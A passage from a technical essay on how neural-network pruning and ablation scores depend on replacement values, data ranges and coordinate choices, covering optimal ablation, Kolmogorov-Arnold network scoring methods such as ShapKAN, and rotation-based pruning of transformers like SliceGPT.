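| Replacement | Unit 1, versions A to C | Unit 1, version D | Unit 2, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for the incoming weight | 0.013 | 3.61 | 3 |
| Zero for the activation | 0.013 | 0.013 | 3 |
| Activation from a random input | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 1.5 |
| Mean activation | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.75 |

The mean is the best constant replacement here. Resampling doubles the expected squared error, because the resampled value varies as much as the original activation and is independent of it.

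Replacing a removed part with zero requires no data, and it is a natural choice for a whole ReLU unit because a unit that is off outputs zero. Rescaling a unit also does not change the effect of zeroing it. But zero is a poor reference for a unit that is always on. Suppose we add a unit that outputs 5 for every input to the example network, and subtract 5 from the output's bias so that the function stays the same. Replacing the new unit with its mean leaves the output unchanged, but zeroing it changes the output by 5 on every input. The average squared change is then 25, so the unit ranks first.

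The mean can be a poor replacement when later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a unit's activation h is 0 for half the inputs and 10 for the other half, and the output is ReLU(h − 6), which is either 0 or 4. Replacing h with its mean, 5, makes the output 0 for every input and gives an average squared error of 8. Setting h to 0 or resampling it gives the same average error. Setting h to 8 makes the output 2 for every input and halves the error to 4, although h is never 8 in the data.

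Li and Janson explain such differences by separating two effects of ablation. Deletion removes the information that a part carried about the input, while spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. If a model relies on one part to distinguish two inputs, deleting that part's information should leave it assigning 50% probability to each answer, whereas inserting the activation from the other input makes it confidently wrong.

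Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as possible for a replacement that doesn't depend on the input. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. The best constant therefore does at least as well as zero, the mean or a resampled value. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

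They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model, using sentences that require identifying who receives an object. They removed each of its 156 attention heads and feedforward layers in turn and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. For the median part, replacement with the optimal constant caused 33% as much damage as replacement with the mean, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as replacement with zero. Most of the damage measured as importance under the other methods therefore came from the choice of replacement.

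The rankings differed too. Li and Janson compared each one with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best earlier method when a suitable matched input exists. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resampling ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

An optimised constant may activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task, as Li and Janson acknowledge. The best constants also depend on which other parts are missing, so a search over many circuits would have to recalculate them for each one. Optimising the constant for each unit separately can also reduce accuracy. When Asiaee used gradients and curvature to choose a constant for each unit of DeiT-Tiny's last block, accuracy before retraining was between 71.6% and 76.1%. Ranking units by variance times squared outgoing norm and replacing the removed ones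 with their means kept accuracy at 83.2% or higher. A more flexible replacement, which predicted each removed unit from the remaining ones, left accuracy below 5%.

Resampled, mean and optimised replacement values all change with the activations when a unit is rescaled or an origin is shifted, so the rankings stay the same. The rankings do depend on the data used to obtain those values. A mean over one task's prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, so a part that supplies only this shared information will seem unimportant. The same part may rank highly if the mean is taken over general text. Both rankings can be correct, because only the second measures the effect of removing the shared information.

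### How much the choice affects findings about language models

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often do not state the replacement value or the reference data. The choice between zeros and means sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics lowered performance by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 points with means, a difference within the margin of error. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zeros to study circuits in five language models, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with means.

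Both of these tests remove a small part of an intact model. Testing whether a circuit is sufficient requires replacing everything outside it, so the replacement affects far more of the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports having to keep more components when the others were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with means. It attributes this to the shared stream of activations that all components of a transformer read from and write to, because zeroing even an irrelevant component can push later ones outside their usual range.

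Zeroing the removed parts can also make a small set of kept parts look more effective than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one selection of heads preserved 69.9% of a Llama model's accuracy when all the other heads were zeroed, but zeroing the selected heads in the intact model lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that zeroing the rest may have removed heads that interfered with the answer. The same caution applies to *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which found that eight components were enough to produce a prediction when everything else at that position was zero. In the 18 models Oskin examined, the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour, and zeroing the other components removes many of those opposing contributions.

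The choice of replacement can change which attribution score seems best. *Matryoshka attribution* repeated its comparison, replacing removed parts with zeros instead of activations from other inputs, and gradient-based methods that had done well did much worse. A score that estimates the effect of one replacement may not predict the effect of another.

Researchers sometimes check the effect of deleting individual weights by replacing them with the average weight of their matrix instead of zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) did this in a small Gemma model and found almost the same effect as with zeros. But the average weight was close to zero, so the two replacements hardly differed. The check also cannot detect the problem in version D, which has the same weights as version A. Detecting it requires the average of the weight's contribution, w·x, which depends on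 the data.

It remains unsettled whether a replacement has to be a value that the network could plausibly produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate hidden pathways that give the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Li and Janson reply that almost any change to one internal part is unnatural in this sense, because the other parts nearly determine its value. They would judge a replacement by its effect on later computation. This standard is more useful but hard to apply, because in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out.

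## When the data range changes: Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Means and variances depend on the input data, so scores based on them can change when a researcher runs the same network on different data. Some researchers who study Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) consider a score good if it stays stable under such changes. These networks learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight, and researchers prune them to read off a formula.

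### A curve on every connection

In an ordinary network a connection multiplies a number by a weight, and the unit it leads to applies a fixed nonlinearity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, reversed these roles. Each connection, or edge, applies its own learned function of one variable, and each neuron only adds up the results:

hⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in one layer, and φⱼᵢ is the curve on the edge from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. The networks are named after a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which shows that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. The curves in the theorem can be too jagged to learn, so Liu and colleagues use smooth ones and allow more layers. Each curve is a spline, a weighted sum of overlapping bumps spaced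 along a grid, usually with a fixed smooth function added.

For example, a KAN can multiply two numbers using the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). One hidden neuron receives x + y, and its outgoing edge squares the sum. Another receives x² + y², and its outgoing edge changes the sign.

To turn a trained KAN into a formula, a researcher replaces each curve with c·f(a·x + b) + d, where f is a familiar function such as a sine or an exponential and a, b, c and d are fitted numbers. *CoxKAN* (Knottenbelt, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure to find formulas for patients' medical risk. The researchers tried a straight line first, then a library of 22 functions, and judged each fit by the share of the curve's variance it explained.

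The formula is readable only if few curves remain, so researchers usually train a larger network than necessary, with a penalty on the size of its curves, and then prune it. The importance scores can be a finding in themselves. Liu and colleagues trained a KAN to predict the signature of a mathematical knot from 17 other properties. With one hidden neuron and about 200 parameters, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for an earlier conventional network of about 300,000 parameters. Three inputs had visibly larger curves than the rest, and a KAN trained on those three alone reached 78.2%.

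### The original pruning score

The original score of an edge is the mean absolute output of its curve over N examples:

|φ|₁ = (1/N) · Σₛ |φ(x⁽ˢ⁾)|

For each neuron, the rule takes the largest incoming edge score and the largest outgoing edge score. It keeps the neuron only if both scores exceed a threshold, which is 0.01 by default (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*).

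As a KAN, the example network has incoming curves 2·x1 and 1·x2 and outgoing curves 0.1·ReLU(z) and 3·ReLU(z). In version A, unit 1 scores 1 on its incoming edge and 0.1 on its outgoing edge, and unit 2 scores 0.5 and 1.5. The rule prunes neurons by the smaller of their two scores, so it removes unit 1 first. Versions C and D give the same scores as version A. In version D, the bias is part of the curve, and 2·x1′ + 20 has the same output as 2·x1 for every example. But in version B, unit 2's incoming score falls to 0.025, so the rule removes unit 2 first.

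KANs have more equivalent forms than ReLU networks. We can multiply all the curves entering a hidden neuron by any nonzero number s and add a constant c to their sum if we replace each outgoing curve φ(z) with φ((z − c)/s). We can also raise one curve by a constant and lower another by the same amount if both lead to the same neuron. All of these operations change the mean absolute output. In practice, the grid has to move with the curve, and the fixed function that many KANs add to the spline may prevent an exact match.

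### Passing importance back from the output

*KAN 2.0* (2024) replaced the original score because it is local: an edge can have a large output and still contribute nothing if the later curves are flat. The new attribution score starts at the output, which has a score of 1, and works backward. Each edge receives

edge score = score of the neuron it enters × (standard deviation of the edge's output) / (standard deviation of that neuron's activation)

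and the score of a neuron is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges.

One test used a KAN trained on y = exp(sin(πx1) + x2²). Many first-layer edges were active but led to neurons whose outgoing edges were inactive, and the new score correctly rated these first-layer edges near zero. Another test used y = (x1² + x2²)² + (x3² + x4²)², in which all four inputs matter equally. The original score ranked x3 and x4 above x1 and x2, while the new score gave all four about the same importance. The original score's error could come from a difference in hidden scale, because a network can enlarge one pair of curves and compress the next curve to compensate.

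Adding a constant to a curve does not change the attribution score, because the curve's standard deviation stays the same. Rescaling a hidden neuron also leaves the score unchanged, because it multiplies the standard deviations of the neuron and its incoming edges by the same factor. In all four versions of the example network, the outgoing edges have standard deviations of 0.058 and 0.87, and the output has 0.87, so unit 1 scores 0.07 and unit 2 scores 1.00. For a single additive output, the squared standard deviation of an outgoing edge is also the error introduced by replacing its neuron with the mean, as calculated in the previous section.

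The score can still mislead when curves cancel. If two extra units both compute x1 and their outgoing curves multiply it by 5 and −5, each scores about 1.66, more than unit 2, although removing both would leave the function unchanged. The backward step also ignores which variations the next curve responds to. Suppose a neuron computes a + b, where a is either 0 or 10 and b lies between 0 and 1, and its outgoing curve has period 10. The output then depends only on b, but a receives nearly all of the neuron's score because it varies more.

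### Small coefficients inside a curve

Pruning can also remove individual bumps from a spline, and the obvious score for a bump is the size of its coefficient. Tavory and Feder (2026), in *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons*, argue that a small coefficient does not show that a bump is redundant. They use Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a parameter would alter the model's predictions on the data. For a KAN with one layer of curves and normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the Fisher information depends on the bumps and the inputs but not on the fitted coefficients.

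In a deeper KAN, a bump has Fisher information only if the data reach it and later layers pass its effect on to the output. Tavory and Feder combine these conditions into a measure called exposure, which is the amount of data that reaches the bump, weighted by how strongly the prediction responds there. They tested it on single curves with 16 bumps, using 24 random seeds. The correlation with Fisher information was 0.75 for exposure after they controlled for coefficient size, and only 0.01 for coefficient size after they controlled for exposure.

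Coefficient size also depends on how the KAN divides constant offsets among the curves entering a neuron. The bumps of a spline add up to 1 at every point of the grid, so adding 5 to all of a curve's coefficients raises the curve by 5 without changing its shape. Lowering another curve entering the same neuron by 5 can cancel the change.

However, Fisher information does not measure the effect of deletion. Deleting a bump with a coefficient of zero does not change the function, whatever the bump's exposure. To estimate that effect, we would need to multiply the curvature by the squared coefficient, as Optimal Brain Damage does for weights. Tavory and Feder do not claim that pruning with their measure gives better networks.

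Deleting a bump is harmless for data that never reach it. But if a researcher trains a KAN on inputs from −1 to 1 and scores it only on inputs from 0 to 1, the scoring data never reach the bumps in the input curves that cover only negative inputs. Deleting those bumps would spoil the predictions for negative inputs.

### Shapley values and ShapKAN

Fan and colleagues propose scoring neurons by their Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose the neurons of a layer join a team one at a time, in random order, and v(S) is the value of the team S. The Shapley value of neuron i is the average increase in value when it joins:

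Shap(i) = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of neurons that joined before i. The values of all the neurons add up to the value of the full team minus that of the empty team. A neuron that never changes the team's value gets zero, and two neurons that make the same difference to every team get the same score.

Shapley values handle the earlier example where gradients failed, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) with both activations equal to 1. Adding either unit first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding the other then changes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

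In ShapKAN, the method of Fan and colleagues, v(S) is the network's average output over the data when only the neurons in S send anything to the next layer. ShapKAN evaluates every subset of neurons in layers of fewer than eight, so a layer of five requires 32 evaluations. For wider layers, it averages over a random sample of the orders in which neurons can be added. It then removes the neurons with the smallest absolute Shapley values, starting with the layer nearest the input.

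Fan and colleagues compared this with the original score on four functions:

- multiplication, x1·x2
- a "special" function, exp(J₀(20·x1) + x2²), where J₀ is an oscillating Bessel function
- a phase transition, tanh(5·(x1⁴ + x2⁴ + x3⁴ − 1)), which changes sharply from −1 to 1
- a "complex" function, exp(sin(πx1) + x2²)

They trained KANs with two or three inputs, five hidden neurons and one output on input values between −1 and 1. They then scored the neurons on that range and on each half of it, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The runs presumably shared a trained network or a starting point, because hidden neurons have no natural order and "neuron 2" would otherwise mean something different in each run.

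The table lists the neurons from most to least important, with an equals sign between neurons that tie to two decimal places.

| Function | Score | Inputs −1 to 1 | Inputs −1 to 0 | Inputs 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Original | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 |
| Multiplication | ShapKAN | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 |
| Special | Original | 1, 2, 3 = 5, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 |
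| Special | ShapKAN | 1, 5, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 3, 2 = 4 |
| Phase transition | Original | 1, 3 = 4, 2, 5 | 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 |
| Phase transition | ShapKAN | 1, 5, 2 = 4, 3 | 1, 5, 4, 2 = 3 | 1, 5, 3, 2, 4 |
| Complex | Original | 2, 3 = 4, 5, 1 | 3, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2 = 5, 1 |
| Complex | ShapKAN | 3, 2, 5, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 1 = 4, 5 | 3, 2, 5, 1, 4 |

For each function, ShapKAN ranks the same two neurons first and second on every range. Under the original score, the top neuron changes with the range for three of the four functions, and for the complex function it is different on every range. ShapKAN's lower ranks are less stable than its top two. For the complex function, neuron 5 falls from third to last on the negative half of the range, and for the phase transition, neuron 3 rises from last to third on the positive half. Keeping the top three neurons for either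 of these functions would therefore give different sets on different ranges.

### Errors and formulas after pruning

Fan and colleagues next removed the same number of neurons by each score, retrained the networks and measured the typical error (root mean square) on test data:

| Function | Neurons removed | Original score | ShapKAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 3 | 0.00055 ± 0.00008 | 0.00031 ± 0.00005 |
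| Special | 3 | 0.558 ± 0.030 | 0.536 ± 0.013 |
| Phase transition | 3 | 0.129 ± 0.041 | 0.109 ± 0.013 |
| Complex | 4 | 0.619 ± 0.015 | 0.612 ± 0.012 |

Only the difference for multiplication is large compared with the variation between runs, and both errors in that case are tiny. That difference also depends on which data range Fan and colleagues used to rank neurons by the original score. They kept neurons 2 and 3, the top two on the full range. On either half of the range, the top two are neurons 1 and 2, the same pair that ShapKAN kept. For the complex function, they would have kept the same neuron as ShapKAN if they had used the original score's ranking on the negative half.

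ShapKAN's advantage is clearer in the fitted formulas for two of the functions. Fan and colleagues scored the neurons on half of the range, kept as many as the known formula required and fitted a function to each remaining curve. For multiplication, ShapKAN led to x1·x2 plus a small constant, while the original score led to −0.01·x2 + 0.01·exp(x1) plus a constant, which hardly varies. For the phase transition, ShapKAN led to a tanh containing three terms, each raised to the fourth power. The original score kept a neuron whose outgoing curve looked quadratic, and the best match for one of its input curves was a sine that explained only 48% of the variance. For the other two functions, both scores kept the same neuron.

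Because a person has to guide the fitting, each of these comparisons used a single trained network, and the result could easily differ for another. These were evidently not the networks in the ranking table, since for multiplication ShapKAN removed neurons 1 and 2, which it ranked highest in the table.

Fan and colleagues also pruned KANs trained on census records, handwritten digits and Airbnb listings. Networks pruned with ShapKAN predicted better than those pruned with the original score. A conventional network of similar size also did well on all three datasets.

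### A new range is not a new coordinate system

Fan and colleagues call ShapKAN shift-invariant and describe its rankings as consistent "regardless of input parameterization". Their experiment does not test this, because it changes the inputs but not the network's parameterization. It resembles the earlier example in which x2 always lies between 0 and 0.01 and the ranking of the two units should change.

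A function-preserving shift would replace x1 with x1 − 10 and move the first-layer curves by the same distance. Every edge would have the same output on every example, so the original score, ShapKAN and the attribution score of *KAN 2.0* would all stay the same. This test therefore could not show which score is better.

How much a ranking should change with the range depends on the function. For example, a KAN can multiply two inputs exactly using one neuron that contributes ½(x1 + x2)² and another that contributes −½(x1² + x2²). If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the average contributions are 0.33 and −0.33, so the neurons tie in magnitude. Restricting both inputs to the same half of the range gives them the same sign, which makes x1 + x2 larger in magnitude on average. The first contribution rises to 0.58 while the second stays at −0.33. The first neuron therefore ranks clearly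 higher on either half because of a real difference in the data.

Stability alone is also too easy to achieve, because a score that used no data, such as the total size of a curve's spline coefficients, would give the same ranking on all three ranges.

Fan and colleagues point out that PyKAN, the standard software for KANs, overwrites its stored activations each time the network runs, so the instability they found can still affect pruning in practice. A researcher who tests a network on one dataset and then prunes it may unknowingly use a ranking based on the test data. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the scoring data deliberately. The same applies to ShapKAN, because its scores are also averages over whatever data it receives.

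### What the Shapley value measures in these networks

In a KAN with one hidden layer and one output, the Shapley value has a very simple form. The output is the sum of the hidden neurons' outgoing curves. Let mᵢ be the average output of neuron i's curve over the data. By ShapKAN's definition of value,

v(S) = average of Σ φᵢ(hᵢ) over the neurons in S = Σ mᵢ over the neurons in S

A neuron therefore adds mᵢ to the value of every set of neurons it is added to, so its Shapley value is mᵢ. ShapKAN ranks neurons by the absolute value of this average, while the original score averages the absolute values. The two scores are equal for any outgoing curve that never changes sign on the data.

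One consequence is that a neuron whose positive and negative contributions average to zero gets a score of zero, even if it determines most of the output. Another is that the scores depend on where the network keeps its constants. In the example network, suppose we raise unit 1's outgoing curve by 1.5 and lower unit 2's by 1.5, which leaves the output unchanged:

| Score | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
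|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute output | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value (mean output) | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| *KAN 2.0* attribution | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The shift preserves the function, yet after it ShapKAN would remove unit 2, which is responsible for almost all the variation in the output. The original score makes the same mistake, but the attribution score does not. Fitting the data cannot rule out such shifts, because the error depends only on the sum of the curves. The usual penalty on the size of the curves discourages large constants that cancel, but it does not make every curve average to zero.

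The derivation also implies that sampling random orders causes no error in these networks. A neuron adds the same amount whenever it joins, so a single order gives the exact Shapley values. Yet Fan and colleagues report a sampling error for the simulated datasets that shrinks as the number of orders grows. Their formula and this result cannot both describe the same calculation on a network with one hidden layer and one output. Fan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may have used deeper networks for this test, or the software may define value differently or use fresh data for each team.

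The published scores for multiplication fit the formula. The average of x1·x2 is zero when the inputs are spread evenly around zero, so the Shapley values on the full range should sum to zero. The shares of neurons 2 and 4 add up to 0.50, and so do those of the other three, as they would if the two groups had opposite signs. This is only weak evidence, because five numbers can often be split by chance into two groups with nearly equal sums.

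In a deeper KAN, later curves combine the contributions of different neurons, so a neuron can add more to one team than to another. Shapley values then reflect interactions that a simple average does not. But a neuron outside the team sends zero to the next layer, so moving a constant between curves can still change the scores.

### Scores and gates that allow for constants

A different definition of value removes the dependence on constants. Suppose we replace the curve of each missing neuron with its mean, and let the value of a team be minus the mean squared change in the output. For a single additive output, this is minus the variance of the missing curves' sum. That variance contains each missing curve's own variance and twice the covariance of each missing pair. Whichever neuron of a pair joins first removes the pair's term, so on average the two share it equally. The Shapley value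 is then

Shap(i) = covariance between neuron i's curve and the network's output

For the example network, this gives scores of 0.0033 and 0.75, wherever the constants are. If we again add the two cancelling units, which contribute 5·x1 and −5·x1, they score 0.083 and −0.083. Their sum of zero is correct if we remove both, but removing only one would change the output more than removing unit 2 would.

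Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, decide which curves to keep during training rather than ranking them in a finished network. They multiply each curve by a gate between 0 and 1 and train the gates together with the curves, with a penalty on the number of open gates. When a gate closes, the remaining curves can learn to supply any constant the network still needs. Gates on the edges alone were not enough to produce small, accurate networks, and the best results came from combining them with a mechanism that chooses how many layers to use. The method does not guarantee that two equivalent networks will keep the same curves, because training can depend on the scale of the curves.

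## Rotated coordinates and directions in parameter space

Rescaling and shifting change a network's coordinates one at a time, so unit 2 of the example network is still recognisable in every version. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so the old and new ones no longer correspond one to one. Nearly all the weights in a transformer connect to a set of coordinates that can be rotated without changing the function the network computes, so a ranking of those weights depends on the choice of axes.

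### Why hidden states can rotate and ReLU units cannot

A transformer alternates attention blocks with feed-forward blocks. Each block reads a long list of numbers for every word and adds its own output to that list, which researchers call the residual stream. Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step puts it on a standard scale. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which in its simplest form divides the list by its norm:

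RMSNorm(x) = x / ‖x‖

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the stream of such a model can rotate freely. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. Some of these matrices also reflect, but pruning researchers call them all rotations. Since ‖xQ‖ = ‖x‖,

RMSNorm(xQ) = xQ / ‖x‖ = RMSNorm(x) · Q

Rotating before the normalisation therefore has the same effect as rotating after it. To rotate the whole stream, we multiply all the parameters that write to it by Q. These are the embedding matrix, which turns words into numbers, and each block's output weights and biases. We then multiply each block's input weights and the final prediction matrix by the transpose Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation, so every block receives exactly what it received before.

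In practice, normalisation steps usually multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, which has to be moved into the next block's input weights before the coordinates are rotated. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction into the preceding output weights. Neither move changes the function the network computes. Once the scales have moved, the stream's coordinates can't be stretched separately or given a new origin, because either change would alter the norm.

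A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately rules out rotation. Suppose we rotate the two sums that enter the ReLUs of the example network by 45 degrees, and rotate back afterwards. At the test point the sums are 1.8 and 0.5, and the rotation turns them into

(1.8 + 0.5)/√2 = 1.63 and (0.5 − 1.8)/√2 = −0.92

ReLU replaces −0.92 with zero. Rotating back then gives 1.15 for both units, and the output is 0.1 × 1.15 + 3 × 1.15 = 3.57 instead of 1.68.

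Scores for whole neurons can stay the same when the residual stream is rotated. A neuron in a feed-forward block writes to the stream through a vector of outgoing weights v, which the rotation turns into vQ. Because v and vQ have the same norm, a score that multiplies the variance of the neuron's activation by the squared norm of its outgoing weights doesn't change. Neither does the norm of its incoming weights. The rotation does change the scores of single weights and of the stream's own coordinates.

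### One matrix in two sets of coordinates

The layer considered here multiplies two coordinates of the stream by a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1. These are the outgoing weights of the example network, but without a ReLU before them. The table compares this matrix with the one that gives the same outputs after the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees. The error is the largest change in the layer's output for an input of norm 1.

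| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, 0 | 2.12, −2.12 |
| Second row | 0, 0.1 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Error after keeping the largest entry | 0.1 | 2.12 |
| Singular values | 3, 0.1 | 3, 0.1 |
| Error after keeping the largest singular direction | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the original coordinates, one entry accounts for nearly all of the layer's output. After the rotation, two entries contribute equally, and deleting either one destroys most of the output. A slightly smaller angle would rank the first entry higher, and a slightly larger angle would rank the second higher. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, Wanda gives the same ranking as magnitude in both columns, so it has the same problem.

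Rotating the axes does not change a matrix's singular values. The largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input, and each subsequent one is the greatest factor for inputs at right angles to the previous singular directions. Keeping the first singular direction preserves a whole pattern of entries, (2.12, −2.12) in the rotated case, and loses only 0.1 in either set of coordinates.

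Singular values can still change when an input is rescaled. If the first input were a length measured in units 1,000 times smaller, as in version C, its weight would fall to 0.003, and the direction that mattered most would rank last. This can't happen in a stream with RMSNorm, where only rotations preserve the function.

### Rotations chosen for pruning

If every rotation gives the same function, an engineer can pick the one that makes pruning least harmful. SliceGPT, the method that Ashkboos and colleagues introduced, proceeds as follows:

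1. Run the model on sample text and record the residual stream.
2. Rotate the stream onto its principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the stream's average squared size lies along each.
3. Delete the last coordinates, together with the rows and columns of the weight matrices that connect to them.

The resulting narrower model has ordinary dense matrices and needs no special hardware. Each block gets its own rotation, so the method adds a matrix between blocks to convert from one set of axes to the next. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25% of the parameters of three language models. LLaMA-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on tasks they had not been fine-tuned for, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. On consumer graphics cards, the pruned LLaMA model needed 64% of the original compute. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) uses the same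 freedom to find rotations that let more efficient, structured matrices replace the originals.

*DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the width of the stream and prunes individual weights. It trains a rotation so that a few weights hold most of the total importance. The method divides the squared importance scores by their sum to form a probability distribution, then minimises its entropy, which is low when a few entries dominate. For the matrix in the table, scored by squared magnitude, the entropy is about 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.70 after the rotation, so this training would turn the rotated matrix back towards the original. The method trains one rotation for each layer's stream and another between the value and output matrices of attention, while the model's own weights stay fixed. An ordinary pruning method then removes weights in the new coordinates.

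The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of several models on the same test text. In each row, the unpruned model computes the same function in both sets of coordinates, up to rounding.

| Model | Weights removed | Score | Pruned in original coordinates | Pruned in rotated coordinates | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Half | Magnitude | 198.88 | 9.27 | 6.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Half | Magnitude | 734.04 | 5.37 | 3.88 |
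| LLaMA3-8B | Half | Wanda | 9.86 | 7.82 | 6.14 |
| LLaMA3-70B | Two of every four | SparseGPT | 10.97 | 6.25 | 2.86 |

Magnitude pruning raises the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B to 734 without rotation, but only to 5, an increase of 1.5 points, with rotation. The comparison slightly favours the rotated models, because each layer keeps an extra dense matrix for the change of axes. In LLaMA3-8B these matrices add about 0.5 billion parameters, or 6.7%, and reduce the speed-up of a pruned layer from 1.33 times to 1.24 times. An addition of this size can hardly explain the difference in perplexity.

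Most of the benefit comes early in the search. On LLaMA3-8B with SparseGPT, 100 steps of training lowered the entropy by 13% and the perplexity from 9.57 to 7.70. Another 1,900 steps lowered the perplexity only to 7.60, and accuracy on other tasks fell from 70.5% to 69.6%, still above the 66.9% without rotation.

Gu and colleagues also state that a rotation preserves a layer's total importance. This is true of the sum of squared weights, but not always of scores that include the inputs. Suppose a unit has weights 1 and 0, on uncorrelated inputs whose mean squares are 1 and 0, and each weight's squared score is the squared weight times its input's mean square. The squared scores add up to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both squared weights and both mean squares are 0.5, so the squared scores add up to 0.5, although the unit's output is the same.

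SliceGPT has a different weakness. Like Variance-Based Pruning, it ignores how strongly later layers respond to what it removes. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, therefore score a direction u by a product:

score(u) = (uᵀCu) · (uᵀHu)

The matrix C holds the average products of pairs of stream coordinates, so uᵀCu is the mean square of the stream along u. H is a curvature matrix, and uᵀHu measures how quickly the model's predictions change when the stream moves along u.

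Finding the directions with the lowest product is difficult, so Thrash and colleagues use the fact that, for any two positive numbers a and b, the product ab is the smallest value of ¼(τa + b/τ)² over all positive τ. For each of five values of τ, they compute the directions along which τC + H/τ is smallest. They then keep the set that does best on a version of the product for many directions at once.

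They compared the method with SliceGPT on five language models, removing between 10% and 30% of the stream's width. The method had lower perplexity than SliceGPT in every comparison. The largest gain they highlight is for Llama 3.2 3B with 30% removed, where perplexity was 30.1 instead of 57.2 (11.8 for the full model), but average accuracy was only 49.4%, compared with 47.4% for SliceGPT. On Llama 3.1 8B with 30% removed, accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 54.0% for SliceGPT and 51.2% for FLAP, which doesn't change the stream. Thrash and colleagues caution that these percentages leave out the parameters of the extra rotation matrices, so the comparison with FLAP isn't like for like.

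In *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, Ning and Rangaraju (2025) tried to extend the idea to hidden units by replacing the nonlinearity. An activation function commutes with every rotation if it only rescales the whole activation vector by a factor that depends on its norm. But such a layer gains almost nothing from being wider than the layer before it. They therefore split each layer's activations into two groups and scale each group by a factor that depends on both norms. The neighbouring weights can then absorb rotations within each group, which preserves the network's function without extra matrices.

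They trained two versions of the image classifier VGG-16, one with the new activation and a standard one with ReLU. They then removed the same share of parameters from every layer, ranking coordinates by the size of their activations. The table gives the percentage of small photographs classified correctly into ten classes, before and after fine-tuning.

| Parameters removed | ReLU | New activation, original axes | New activation, rotated axes |
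|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 50%, before fine-tuning | 50.5 | 58.4 | 89.0 |
| 70%, before fine-tuning | 18.6 | 10.0 | 85.1 |
| 50%, after fine-tuning | 92.9 | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| 70%, after fine-tuning | 92.3 | 85.7 | 88.2 |

The networks in the last two columns compute the same function before pruning, but at 70% pruning one performs at chance while the other still works. Most of this difference disappears after fine-tuning, as it did for the scores in earlier sections. The ReLU network also performs better after fine-tuning at every pruning level, so an engineer would have little reason to switch. The method doesn't help someone understand an existing ReLU network either, because it requires training a different network.

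### Do the trained axes have a special status?

The loss is the same for every rotation of the residual stream, so ranking its coordinates, or the individual weights attached to them, requires a reason to prefer one basis. The basis in which the weights are saved could be a good choice if training gives its axes a special role, and there is evidence that training does this.

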